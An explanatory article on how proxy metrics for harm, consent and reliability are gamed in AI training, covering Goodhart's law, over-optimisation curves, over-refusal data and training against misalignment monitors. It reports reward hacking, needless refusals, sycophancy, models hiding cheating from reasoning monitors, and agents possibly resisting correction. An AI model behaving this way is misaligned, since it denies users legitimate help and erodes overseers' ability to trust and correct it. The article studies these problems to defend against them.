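# How measures of harm, consent and reliability are gamed or captured in AI training, and how to defend them

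## What a proxy value metric is and where it enters AI training

A proxy value metric is a score that AI developers use in training or testing as a stand-in for something people value, such as avoiding harm, having consent or being reliable. Developers cannot compute these qualities from a model's output, so they measure something related, such as the share of dangerous requests the model refuses or a classifier's estimate of how toxic its text is. A model can raise the score without improving on the quality developers want, called the true objective, and people with a stake in the score can influence what it measures.

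For example, the AI company Anthropic trained an early chat assistant to score well on harmlessness, as judged by a second model that had learned from human judgements. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that many versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on hostile prompts, and declining is easier to learn than helping. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that crowdworkers had contributed to the problem by rewarding evasive replies to harmful inputs. It points out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely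 useless.

A toxicity score can lead to the same outcome. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used a reward of 1 minus the score from Perspective API, a widely used classifier that rates text from 0 (non-toxic) to 1 (toxic). Under that formula, any bland sentence gets nearly the full reward, whatever the user asked. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older language model, on text rewritten to remove toxicity. The model's probability of toxic output fell from 0.54 to 0.18, but the proportion of distinct three-word sequences in its writing also fell, from 0.46 to 0.22. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, but at about 31 per cent it had little room to fall.

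*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) still describes over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, as a frequent result of safety training that existing remedies only partly reduce. One response, in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), is to shift the target of safety training from the decision to refuse towards the safety of the output.

### Objective, proxy and instrument

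A toxicity score involves an objective, a proxy and an instrument. The objective is text that does not harm people. The proxy is toxicity, which Perspective's developers define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The instrument is the classifier, trained on online comments that human annotators labelled.

A developer can repair one of these without touching the others. A polite recipe for poison is harmful but not toxic, so even a perfect toxicity classifier would miss the harm. The classifier can also misjudge toxicity itself. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points to false alarms on text that merely mentions an identity, for instance with the word "gay". The paper also cautions that Perspective's score expresses how likely a text is to be toxic, so a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily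 more severely toxic than one that scores 0.5.

When people do the scoring, the scores depend partly on the instructions they are given. The rating guide in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) requires raters to give a refusal such as "I can't answer this question" a 0 for harmlessness unless it offers some next step. Anthropic's team had earlier judged almost the same sentence sufficient for a very good score.

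Developers accept these gaps because they seldom have a choice. The true objective may be too sparse to train on, like a research breakthrough (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026), or too hard to specify, like an appropriately polite tone. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) define the whole alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy. They say this gap can vanish when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker accepts the proof. Nobody has such a checker for harm, consent or reliability.

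### From ratings to a training signal

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses r\*(x, y) for the true value of output y for prompt x. Nobody observes this value, so training uses a proxy, r̃(x, y), which developers build from human annotations, AI labels or programs that verify outputs.

Human ratings are usually comparisons, in which a rater reads two replies and picks the better one. Raters often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which pairs of raters agreed 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Raters agreed with the researchers who hired them 63 to 77 per cent of the time.

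Ratings are also slow and expensive, so developers train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to score outputs, and use its scores to train another model. In the version that Bai and colleagues used, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50 per cent. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73 per cent. These predictions matched raters' choices well on familiar kinds of text. They were badly wrong on a question about how US presidential elections work, where the reward model scored a fluent reply with subtle errors far above an honest "I don't know". The researchers had written the bad reply themselves, and it probably differed from the model-written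 text in the training data. Replies that exploit a reward model are often less subtle. The examples in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) are overly cautious or overly long.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. It saves the work of collecting new ratings, but it misses some flaws. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares ways of training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write stories. Training directly on the model's own verification of its work raised a repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, and strings of stray symbols appeared mid-sentence. A different training scheme lowered the repetition score to 7.52, so the damage depends on how developers use the judge.

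Automatic checks are programs that test for something definite, such as whether code runs or an answer contains certain keywords. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a keyword check for a model that labels requests as harmful or harmless and explains each label. The model could score highly even when it labeled a request harmful and argued in its explanation that the request was harmless. The developers then used an LLM judge that awards a point only if every check passes.

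### What training does with the score

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt, the instrument scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. A common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, compares each reply's score with the average for all the replies to that prompt. A reply that scores above the average can therefore become more probable even when all the replies are poor.

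In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n outputs, scores them and keeps the best one, without changing the model's weights. Welbl and colleagues used a similar method, drawing up to four continuations of a text and stopping at the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, they kept the one with the lowest score. On non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations counted as toxic fell from 0.44 to 0.05. They evaluated the results with a different classifier, Perspective, which served as a held-out measure, meaning one that developers keep out of training and use only to check results.

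Both methods move the output away from what the model originally produced. KL divergence measures how far. For each possible output x, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after training, π(x), and before, π₀(x), and average these logarithms in proportion to how often the trained model produces each output:

D(π, π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. If training shifts the split to 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If training makes the model always answer "yes", the divergence is about 0.69 nats.

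Developers often subtract a multiple β of this divergence from the reward. Korbak and colleagues show what happens otherwise: the optimum is a model that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. This is true even of a perfect reward, so the collapse is a separate problem from a bad proxy. With the penalty, the optimum becomes

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each text keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. At β = 1, a one-point lead multiplies a text's odds against a rival by about 2.7. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

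The penalty is also used to keep the model near the kind of text its reward model was trained on. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) describes a version of GPT-2 trained with a target divergence of 18 nats. On toxic prompts, its toxicity probability dropped from 0.70 to 0.04. Perplexity, a measure of how badly text fits ordinary writing, stayed near its old level on most topics but rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion.

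### Benchmarks and release decisions

After training, developers use proxies again to evaluate the model. One such proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Safety testers often measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that a judge counts as successful. Benchmarks also become targets, because developers use the results to choose between versions of a model. *CheatBench* (2026) notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools, can now act on the environments used to evaluate them. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis corrects its coding-agent scores for gaming.

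Before a release, somebody has to decide from the scores whether the system is good enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a separate pass mark for each requirement, so that a high score for routine driving, for example, cannot make up for hitting a rare obstacle. A bad version can still get good scores and be released. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* recounts that OpenAI had to roll back a version of ChatGPT that was over-optimised for pleasing users rather than giving them accurate responses.

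### Goodhart's law

The general observation is older than machine learning. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when policymakers put pressure on it to control something. Related formulations by the social scientist Donald Campbell date from 1969. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997 while discussing audits of British universities, drawing on a chapter by Keith Hoskin.

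The later wording is catchier but omits Goodhart's qualifications. He wrote that a regularity tends to collapse under pressure, so a measure may survive light use as a target. In AI training, the regularity is the correlation between the proxy and the true objective across ordinary outputs. Early in training, a higher score usually does mean better output. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the correlation may no longer hold. Anthropic's assistant had reached that region on harmlessness, where its scores were in the upper tail of the reward model's training data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy score means a worse result on the true objective.

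### Gaming and capture

Gaming means raising a score without improving the true objective, whether or not anyone intends it. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, on a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and length, and logged correctness separately. The reward climbed steadily, but accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072 because the share of replies containing a properly formatted answer fell from 0.900 to 0.109. Replies had grown until they filled the 256-token limit, so some of the missing answers may have been cut off. The experiment cannot separate that from a learned habit of not committing to an answer, but the reward did not measure either. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes more generally, from earlier work, that the gap between the score and the true objective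 is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent.

People game measures on purpose. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Volkswagen, which built cars that bypassed emissions monitors.

In capture, a party with a stake in a score gains control over what is measured, how it is scored or who scores it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government set itself a target of 100,000 tests a day. The target at first meant tests carried out and later meant testing capacity, so the government decided what counted towards a target it had to meet. A system can do something similar if it has access to the scoring. GenProg, an automatic bug-fixing program, had to make another program's output match a file of correct answers. It deleted the file, and the test passed. GenProg's developers needed to put the answer file out of its reach.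 Harder test cases would not have helped, although a more realistic road test might have caught Volkswagen.

Besides held-out measures, researchers have three kinds of defence. Adversarial calibration means searching for cases that a measure scores wrongly, labelling them, correcting the measure and testing it again on unseen cases. Grounding ties a score to evidence that the scored system cannot easily influence. For example, *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) derives an LLM judge's marking scheme from runs with known outcomes, because an ungrounded judge can drift towards rewarding fluency. In a multi-agent check, several models rather than one score, question or audit an output.

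### Harm, consent and reliability

Harm is damage to someone's wellbeing or interests, and it happens outside the text. The same facts about a drug dose may help a pharmacist and endanger a person in crisis. Refusal and toxicity are visible in the text, but one can change without the other. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a Llama model complied with more harmful requests after more fine-tuning, while the average toxicity of its responses changed little. Other harms, such as stereotyping, may show only as a pattern across many outputs.

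Consent means that a person agrees freely, understands what they are agreeing to and can change their mind. A system records only traces of this, such as clicks, ratings and continued use. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that clicks and watch time are easy to measure but often work against wellbeing. They note that platforms which maximised click-through as a proxy for enjoyment addicted many of their users. A system can also obtain approval by deceiving the person who gives it, and the recorded click doesn't show whether the person was deceived.

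Reliability means that a system does what people depend on it to do every time, including in situations nobody tested. Tests cover only a sample of possible inputs, so code can pass every supplied test and still fail on the next input. Stated confidence partly remedies this if it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains 70 per cent of the time. But a forecaster who quotes the long-run average every day can also be calibrated, and that forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A system can also look more accurate by abstaining, or declining to answer, more often. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model was right on 66 per cent of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, up from 56 per cent before training.

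## How far a proxy can be optimised, and when to stop

Most proxies can be optimised to some extent before a higher score starts to mean a worse result. How far depends on why the score and the true objective differ.

### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that Garrabrant first set out in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. These mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies.

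Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. If a score is the true value plus noise, the top-scoring item is probably both good and lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Suppose that the quality of replies and the random error in their scores are both normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reply that scores 4 then has an expected quality of only 2. Higher-scoring replies are still better on average, but by only half the difference in their scores. Every inexact measure has this problem, but developers can allow for it by discounting the noisier scores.

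Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone checked the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Suppose raters compare replies of 50 to 200 words and usually prefer the longer one. A reward model may learn that every extra word helps. If usefulness peaks at 400 words, the ratings contain no evidence of it, and training can produce replies of 2,000 words. In other cases the relationship itself changes at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit, a fault that more readings in ordinary weather would not reveal.

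Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be long. A reward model that learns to credit length will then encourage longer answers that are no more informative. Intervening can also change a relationship that held at first. For example, a wind map may be accurate until someone uses it to place so many windmills that they slow the wind.

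Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. An agent can also exploit a measure without changing it. Suppose a developer filters training text with a classifier that overrates politeness. An advertiser who knows this can write very polite advertisements, which the filter will select. With a stricter filter, these advertisements would make up an even larger share of the selected text.

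Collecting more ratings of ordinary replies reduces random error but does little about the other three problems. Developers need ratings of unusual outputs to address extremal failures, and experiments that change one feature at a time to address causal ones. When there is an adversary, they also have to consider who knows how the measure works.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy must be like to be safe under any amount of optimisation. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. A language model is one example. Write J₁ for a policy's expected true reward and J₂ for its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

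J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, the proxy favours the policy that is truly worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because it never ranks a worse plan strictly above a better one.

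That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans just the attic, while another cleans the attic and kitchen 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. The proxy scores the first policy higher, at 1 against 0.9, even though its true value is 1 and the second's is 1.8.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, when every policy is considered, including random ones.

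Changing a policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, for a geometric reason. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies. Whenever two directions differ, some step makes progress in one and loses ground in the other. For example, if one hiker wants to go north and another north-east, walking two kilometres west and one north helps the first but sets the second back.

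A proxy can still be hacked when the only policies considered are those that score nearly as well as possible on it. Limiting the choice to a finite set of policies can prevent this, because every finite set allows at least one unhackable pair of rewards in which neither is constant and the two are not equivalent. However, a developer's proxy may not belong to such a pair.

The definition is deliberately strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one worse policy above a better one, even if training would never move from the better policy to the worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, which starts from a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's ordinary behaviour, but may diverge from it completely elsewhere. Optimisation counts as reward hacking when the true reward drops below a threshold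 set by the base policy. This is closer to a developer's practical question of whether training has made the model worse.

### Why rare, large errors matter most

The theorem says that almost any proxy can fail, but not how badly. That depends largely on the biggest errors in the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

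M = G + ξ

If the error in a measure follows a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. Goodhart's law then holds only in a weak form, and a high score still reflects some real quality. A power-law distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible. If the error's tail is heavier than the goal's, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and among them the correlation between measure and goal becomes negative.

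Suppose, to simplify, that one reply in 1,000 contains a phrase that wrongly adds 20 points to its score, and that scores otherwise vary by only a point or so. If a developer draws ten replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that any of them contains the phrase is about 1 per cent, so a trial of that size would probably look fine. With 10,000 replies, at least one will almost certainly contain the phrase, and the developer will keep a reply of only average quality.

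A KL penalty may not prevent this. According to the subtitle of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors in the reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, cites that paper on this point.

Suppose the original model produces a certain output once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising its probability to 1 per cent adds about 10 points to the average score, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08 nats. If the reward model's errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.08 nats could raise the average error by no more than about 0.4 points.

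Capping the score prevents such extreme scores but does not make the measure accurate, because worthless text can also reach the cap. Bland sentences, for example, get the best possible score on a toxicity measure.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

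Best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes how fast true reward rises at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is easy to work out an example. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the results are:

| Replies drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
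|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.40 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), or 1.67, which corresponds to about 43 replies. By around 180,000 replies, the whole gain is gone. The proxy score keeps rising throughout the table, so a developer watching only that score would see no reason to stop. Stopping too early loses little of the reward in this example, because ten replies already achieve 92 per cent of the maximum.

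For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The coefficients must be fitted separately for each method, so a KL budget that works for best-of-n selection is a poor guide to the right budget for reinforcement learning.

These curves date from 2022 and come from models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might break down for models that could. Agents can now act on the environments that evaluate them, so developers should not assume that the decline will be as smooth as in the table.

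### How the budget depends on data

The 2022 formulas do not say how the peak moves when a developer collects more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address that question. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible replies vary normally with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons between replies and a KL budget of K. The gain over the original model is then at most roughly

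σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)})

where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and log(pM) sets the limit. With a small budget, the model cannot move far enough to use what the data contain. With a large one, the data run out of information about which replies are better.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who doubles that number can add about 0.7 nats to the budget, whether they started with a thousand comparisons or a million. The peak at 43 replies in the example above would hold for only one size of dataset.

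To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and looked for the peak reward using up to 8,192 replies per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. The trend held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the preference labels, but the fit was somewhat looser.

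The exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slow pace. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as the square root, and slightly better with noisy labels. The square root fitted better for the two larger proxies. Either way, a developer who collects 500 times as much data should expect a modest improvement. If p is 1, that much extra data raises the theoretical ceiling by about 40 per cent.

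The theory also describes a milder failure than the 2022 curves show. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, so optimising too far wastes effort but doesn't lower true reward. Real reward models are worse estimates, and optimising them too far can lower true reward. The theory also assumes that rewards are normally distributed. The experiments didn't use human preferences or train a chat model. They only reweighted or selected replies that a model had already written.

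### What the proxy leaves out

More data cannot help with something the proxy never counts. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of the features that matter. Fully optimising the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its minimum, because any resources still spent on those features could raise the score instead.

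In one of Neth's examples, the value of a state of the world is its happiness x plus its beauty y. Neither can be negative, and resources allow only combinations where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness gives x = 4.25 and y = 0. This would lower the world's value from 6 to 4.25 if it started with 3 of each, but raise it from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

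Whether complete optimisation does harm therefore depends on the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for failure does not account for this, because it guarantees harm only if uncounted features can fall far enough. It also does not cover cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes another condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some uncounted feature is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If so, optimising the proxy far enough always leaves things worse than they were at the start.

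An assistant trained only for harmlessness probably meets this condition. Its users already get some useful answers, and an assistant that says "I don't know" to everything would be worse than the one they have. However, the result concerns only the long run. It does not estimate how much optimisation is safe, and it assumes that counted and uncounted features always compete for resources.

### A case from production

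In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how over-optimisation affected a product with millions of users. They developed 15 versions of a chat model that plays user-created characters on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, they collected conversations, trained reward models on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply, and trained the chat model to score highly on those reward models. After the public launch, they compared each new version with the current one for a week, assigning users to each at random.

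These tests mainly measured engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which users were active, and engagement depth, the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. The team also calculated a win rate, how often a reward model rated the new version's reply above the old version's.

Successful versions usually had win rates of 50 to 65 per cent. Version 12 reached 70.7 per cent on prompts from user traffic, but 43.7 per cent on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth rose by 0.05 per cent. The team concluded that the model had overfitted to the user conversations used to build the reward model. The team now tries to keep win rates below 65 per cent, ideally at 60 per cent, and treats a wide gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning.

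Versions 13 to 15 followed the rule, and engagement rose again. This is encouraging, but the threshold is based on one clear failure among eight public releases, and the team changed its data and annotation guidelines at the same time. Another product could need a different threshold. The rule also limits the change at each step but not the total change across versions, because each version is compared only with the one before it.

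Small steps make sense because reward models go out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices with 72.5 per cent accuracy on that month's batch of fixed conversations, but only 56 to 58 per cent on the next three batches. On live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 61 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing. Retraining on each new batch restored much of the accuracy.

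Nie and colleagues also tried to learn from users' thumbs-up reactions, and found several biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model of their reactions favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up are common at the end of a conversation, where people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the model rewards flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict reactions by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
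- The model gives too much weight to the mood of earlier messages.

The team decided not to use these reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It now uses them only to help rank candidate replies when selecting training examples.

Correcting a reward model does not always stop the behaviour it seemed to cause. When the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, the chat model's replies still went from an average of 0.2 emojis to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chat model was copying emojis from earlier messages in the training prompts, so the team had to clean the prompts too.

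The live tests exposed the problem with version 12 because they directly measured engagement, the stated goal. But engagement is a proxy for whatever people get from these conversations. A character that kept lonely users talking for longer would pass the test whether or not it did them good. Average depth can even rise because the least active users quit. A 60 per cent win rate keeps the reward model in line with engagement, but it cannot show whether more engagement serves users' interests.

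### Limits and stopping rules

Besides a KL penalty, developers can use early stopping, which ends training before the model has moved too far from its starting point, but neither repairs the proxy. A KL penalty also cannot distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, so it may penalise a better explanation as much as a trick that fools the reward model. Developers can try to delay the decline in the model's actual performance by using adversarially trained reward models or ensembles, but they still have to decide when to stop.

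Neth discusses "chill optimisation", in which the developer optimises the best available proxy until things start to get worse, then stops, builds a better proxy and begins again. The developer only needs to know whether true value is rising or falling, which is easier than measuring it. The strategy does not guarantee any improvement, because things may get worse immediately. It also assumes that somebody notices the decline and that the system can still be switched off.

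Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, consider it too risky to keep optimising general-purpose AI until a decline appears. They argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and that a capable agent past that point may resist correction. They therefore want a principled limit on optimisation that applies before any decline.

Their case depends on treating the severe form of Goodhart's law as the likely default. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the severity depends on the tails of the error. Developers rarely know those tails, so the severe form is hard to rule out, but this doesn't show that it is likely. Developers also can't be sure that a limit set in advance lies below the breaking point if nobody can locate that point.

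The choice between the two approaches depends on how quickly harm shows and whether anyone can undo it. Stopping after a decline worked for version 12, because a one-week test revealed the problem and the next version could correct it. It would work badly for emotional dependence that took a year to develop, or for an agent that could disable its own monitoring.

### Training on a measure or holding it back

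Any rule for stopping needs a measure that training has not already distorted. Developers who build a good measure have to decide whether to train on it or save it for checking.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues for saving a misalignment test for validation instead of training on it. Suppose that only 10 per cent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developers intend. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones, but a slight change would let any misaligned model pass. If the developer trains on the test, misaligned models will probably acquire that change. A pass is then no evidence of alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10 per cent.

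Now suppose the developer trains without the test, discards any model that fails and tries another idea. The probability that the first model to pass is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Only 18 per cent of models pass, so the developer has to train five or six models on average to get one that does. Half the models that pass are still misaligned. With worse odds, the benefit nearly disappears. MacDermott calculates that if 1 per cent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, the method finds an aligned model about 2 per cent of the time.

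The calculation also treats every attempt as an independent draw. One reader of the post objected that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, so if alignment is hard, nearly all of them may fail. Developers also look at what failed and adjust their next idea, which puts some optimisation pressure on the held-out test. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to the test this way, but says this is far less of a problem in practice than training on it.

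One argument for training on good measures is that developers already train on proxies, such as ratings from people and AI judges. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a survey of the dispute, argues that this training has made current models fairly well aligned in most situations. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

Another reader of MacDermott's post noted that training on a test can increase the share of aligned models even as it weakens the test. If training raised that share from 10 to 60 per cent but made the test useless, the developer would have a 60 per cent chance of an aligned model on the first attempt, which is better than a 50 per cent chance after five or six attempts.

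The disagreement is therefore about whether training more easily produces real improvement or a way to fool the measure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites evidence for both. In some experiments, models trained against a monitor of their reasoning kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. In others, training against accurate or varied detectors made models more honest. The survey favours using some measures in training and reserving others for evaluation.

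That division helps only if the reserved measures fail on different cases. Nie and colleagues trained their chat model with one kind of reward model and evaluated it with two, but both kinds started from the same language model and learned from preference data collected by the same pipeline, so they could easily share blind spots. The clearer warnings about version 12 came from conversations with other people, both internal testers and people in the live test. Developers can check for shared blind spots by training on one measure and then seeing whether the others still detect the failures that remain.

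## Measuring harm

Developers usually estimate harm from refusal rates, toxicity scores, attack success rates or safety-benchmark scores. There is a cheap way to do well on each:

| Stand-in | Cheapest way to a good score |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Refuse everything |
| Toxicity score | Write bland text, or reword the same content so that the classifier misses it |
| Attack success rate | Refuse everything, or write replies that the judge misreads as harmless |
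| Safety-benchmark score | Call everything unsafe if the test is to spot unsafe actions, or fail at the task if the test counts completed harmful tasks |

A model that refuses every request scores near-perfectly on the first three rows, because a polite refusal is also non-toxic. To detect this, developers have to test the model on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

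*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The request is harmless, but a model with strong safety training may refuse it because it contains the words "how to kill a python".

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such refusals to the training data. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to associate features of those requests with refusal, including some that are harmless in themselves. If many of the harmful requests begin with "how to kill", for instance, the model may refuse other requests that begin the same way.

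A high refusal rate doesn't even show that a model refuses the right things. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They measured the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts to which it gives an unsafe reply. Across the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, or practically zero. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless prompts that look dangerous:

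| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused four in ten harmless prompts and still gave unsafe replies to more than one in ten harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a low rate of harmful compliance does not require many needless refusals. However, this is a comparison between models, and making a particular model more cautious may still lead it to refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones.

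The over-refusal figures are also more reliable than the others. Al Hasan and Biswas used two LLM judges, which largely agreed about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance.

Developers who report only overall rates can miss large differences in how a model treats different groups of people. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32 per cent of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Another model, Airavata, gave unsafe replies to 8.99 per cent of harmful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model.

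### Always answering "unsafe"

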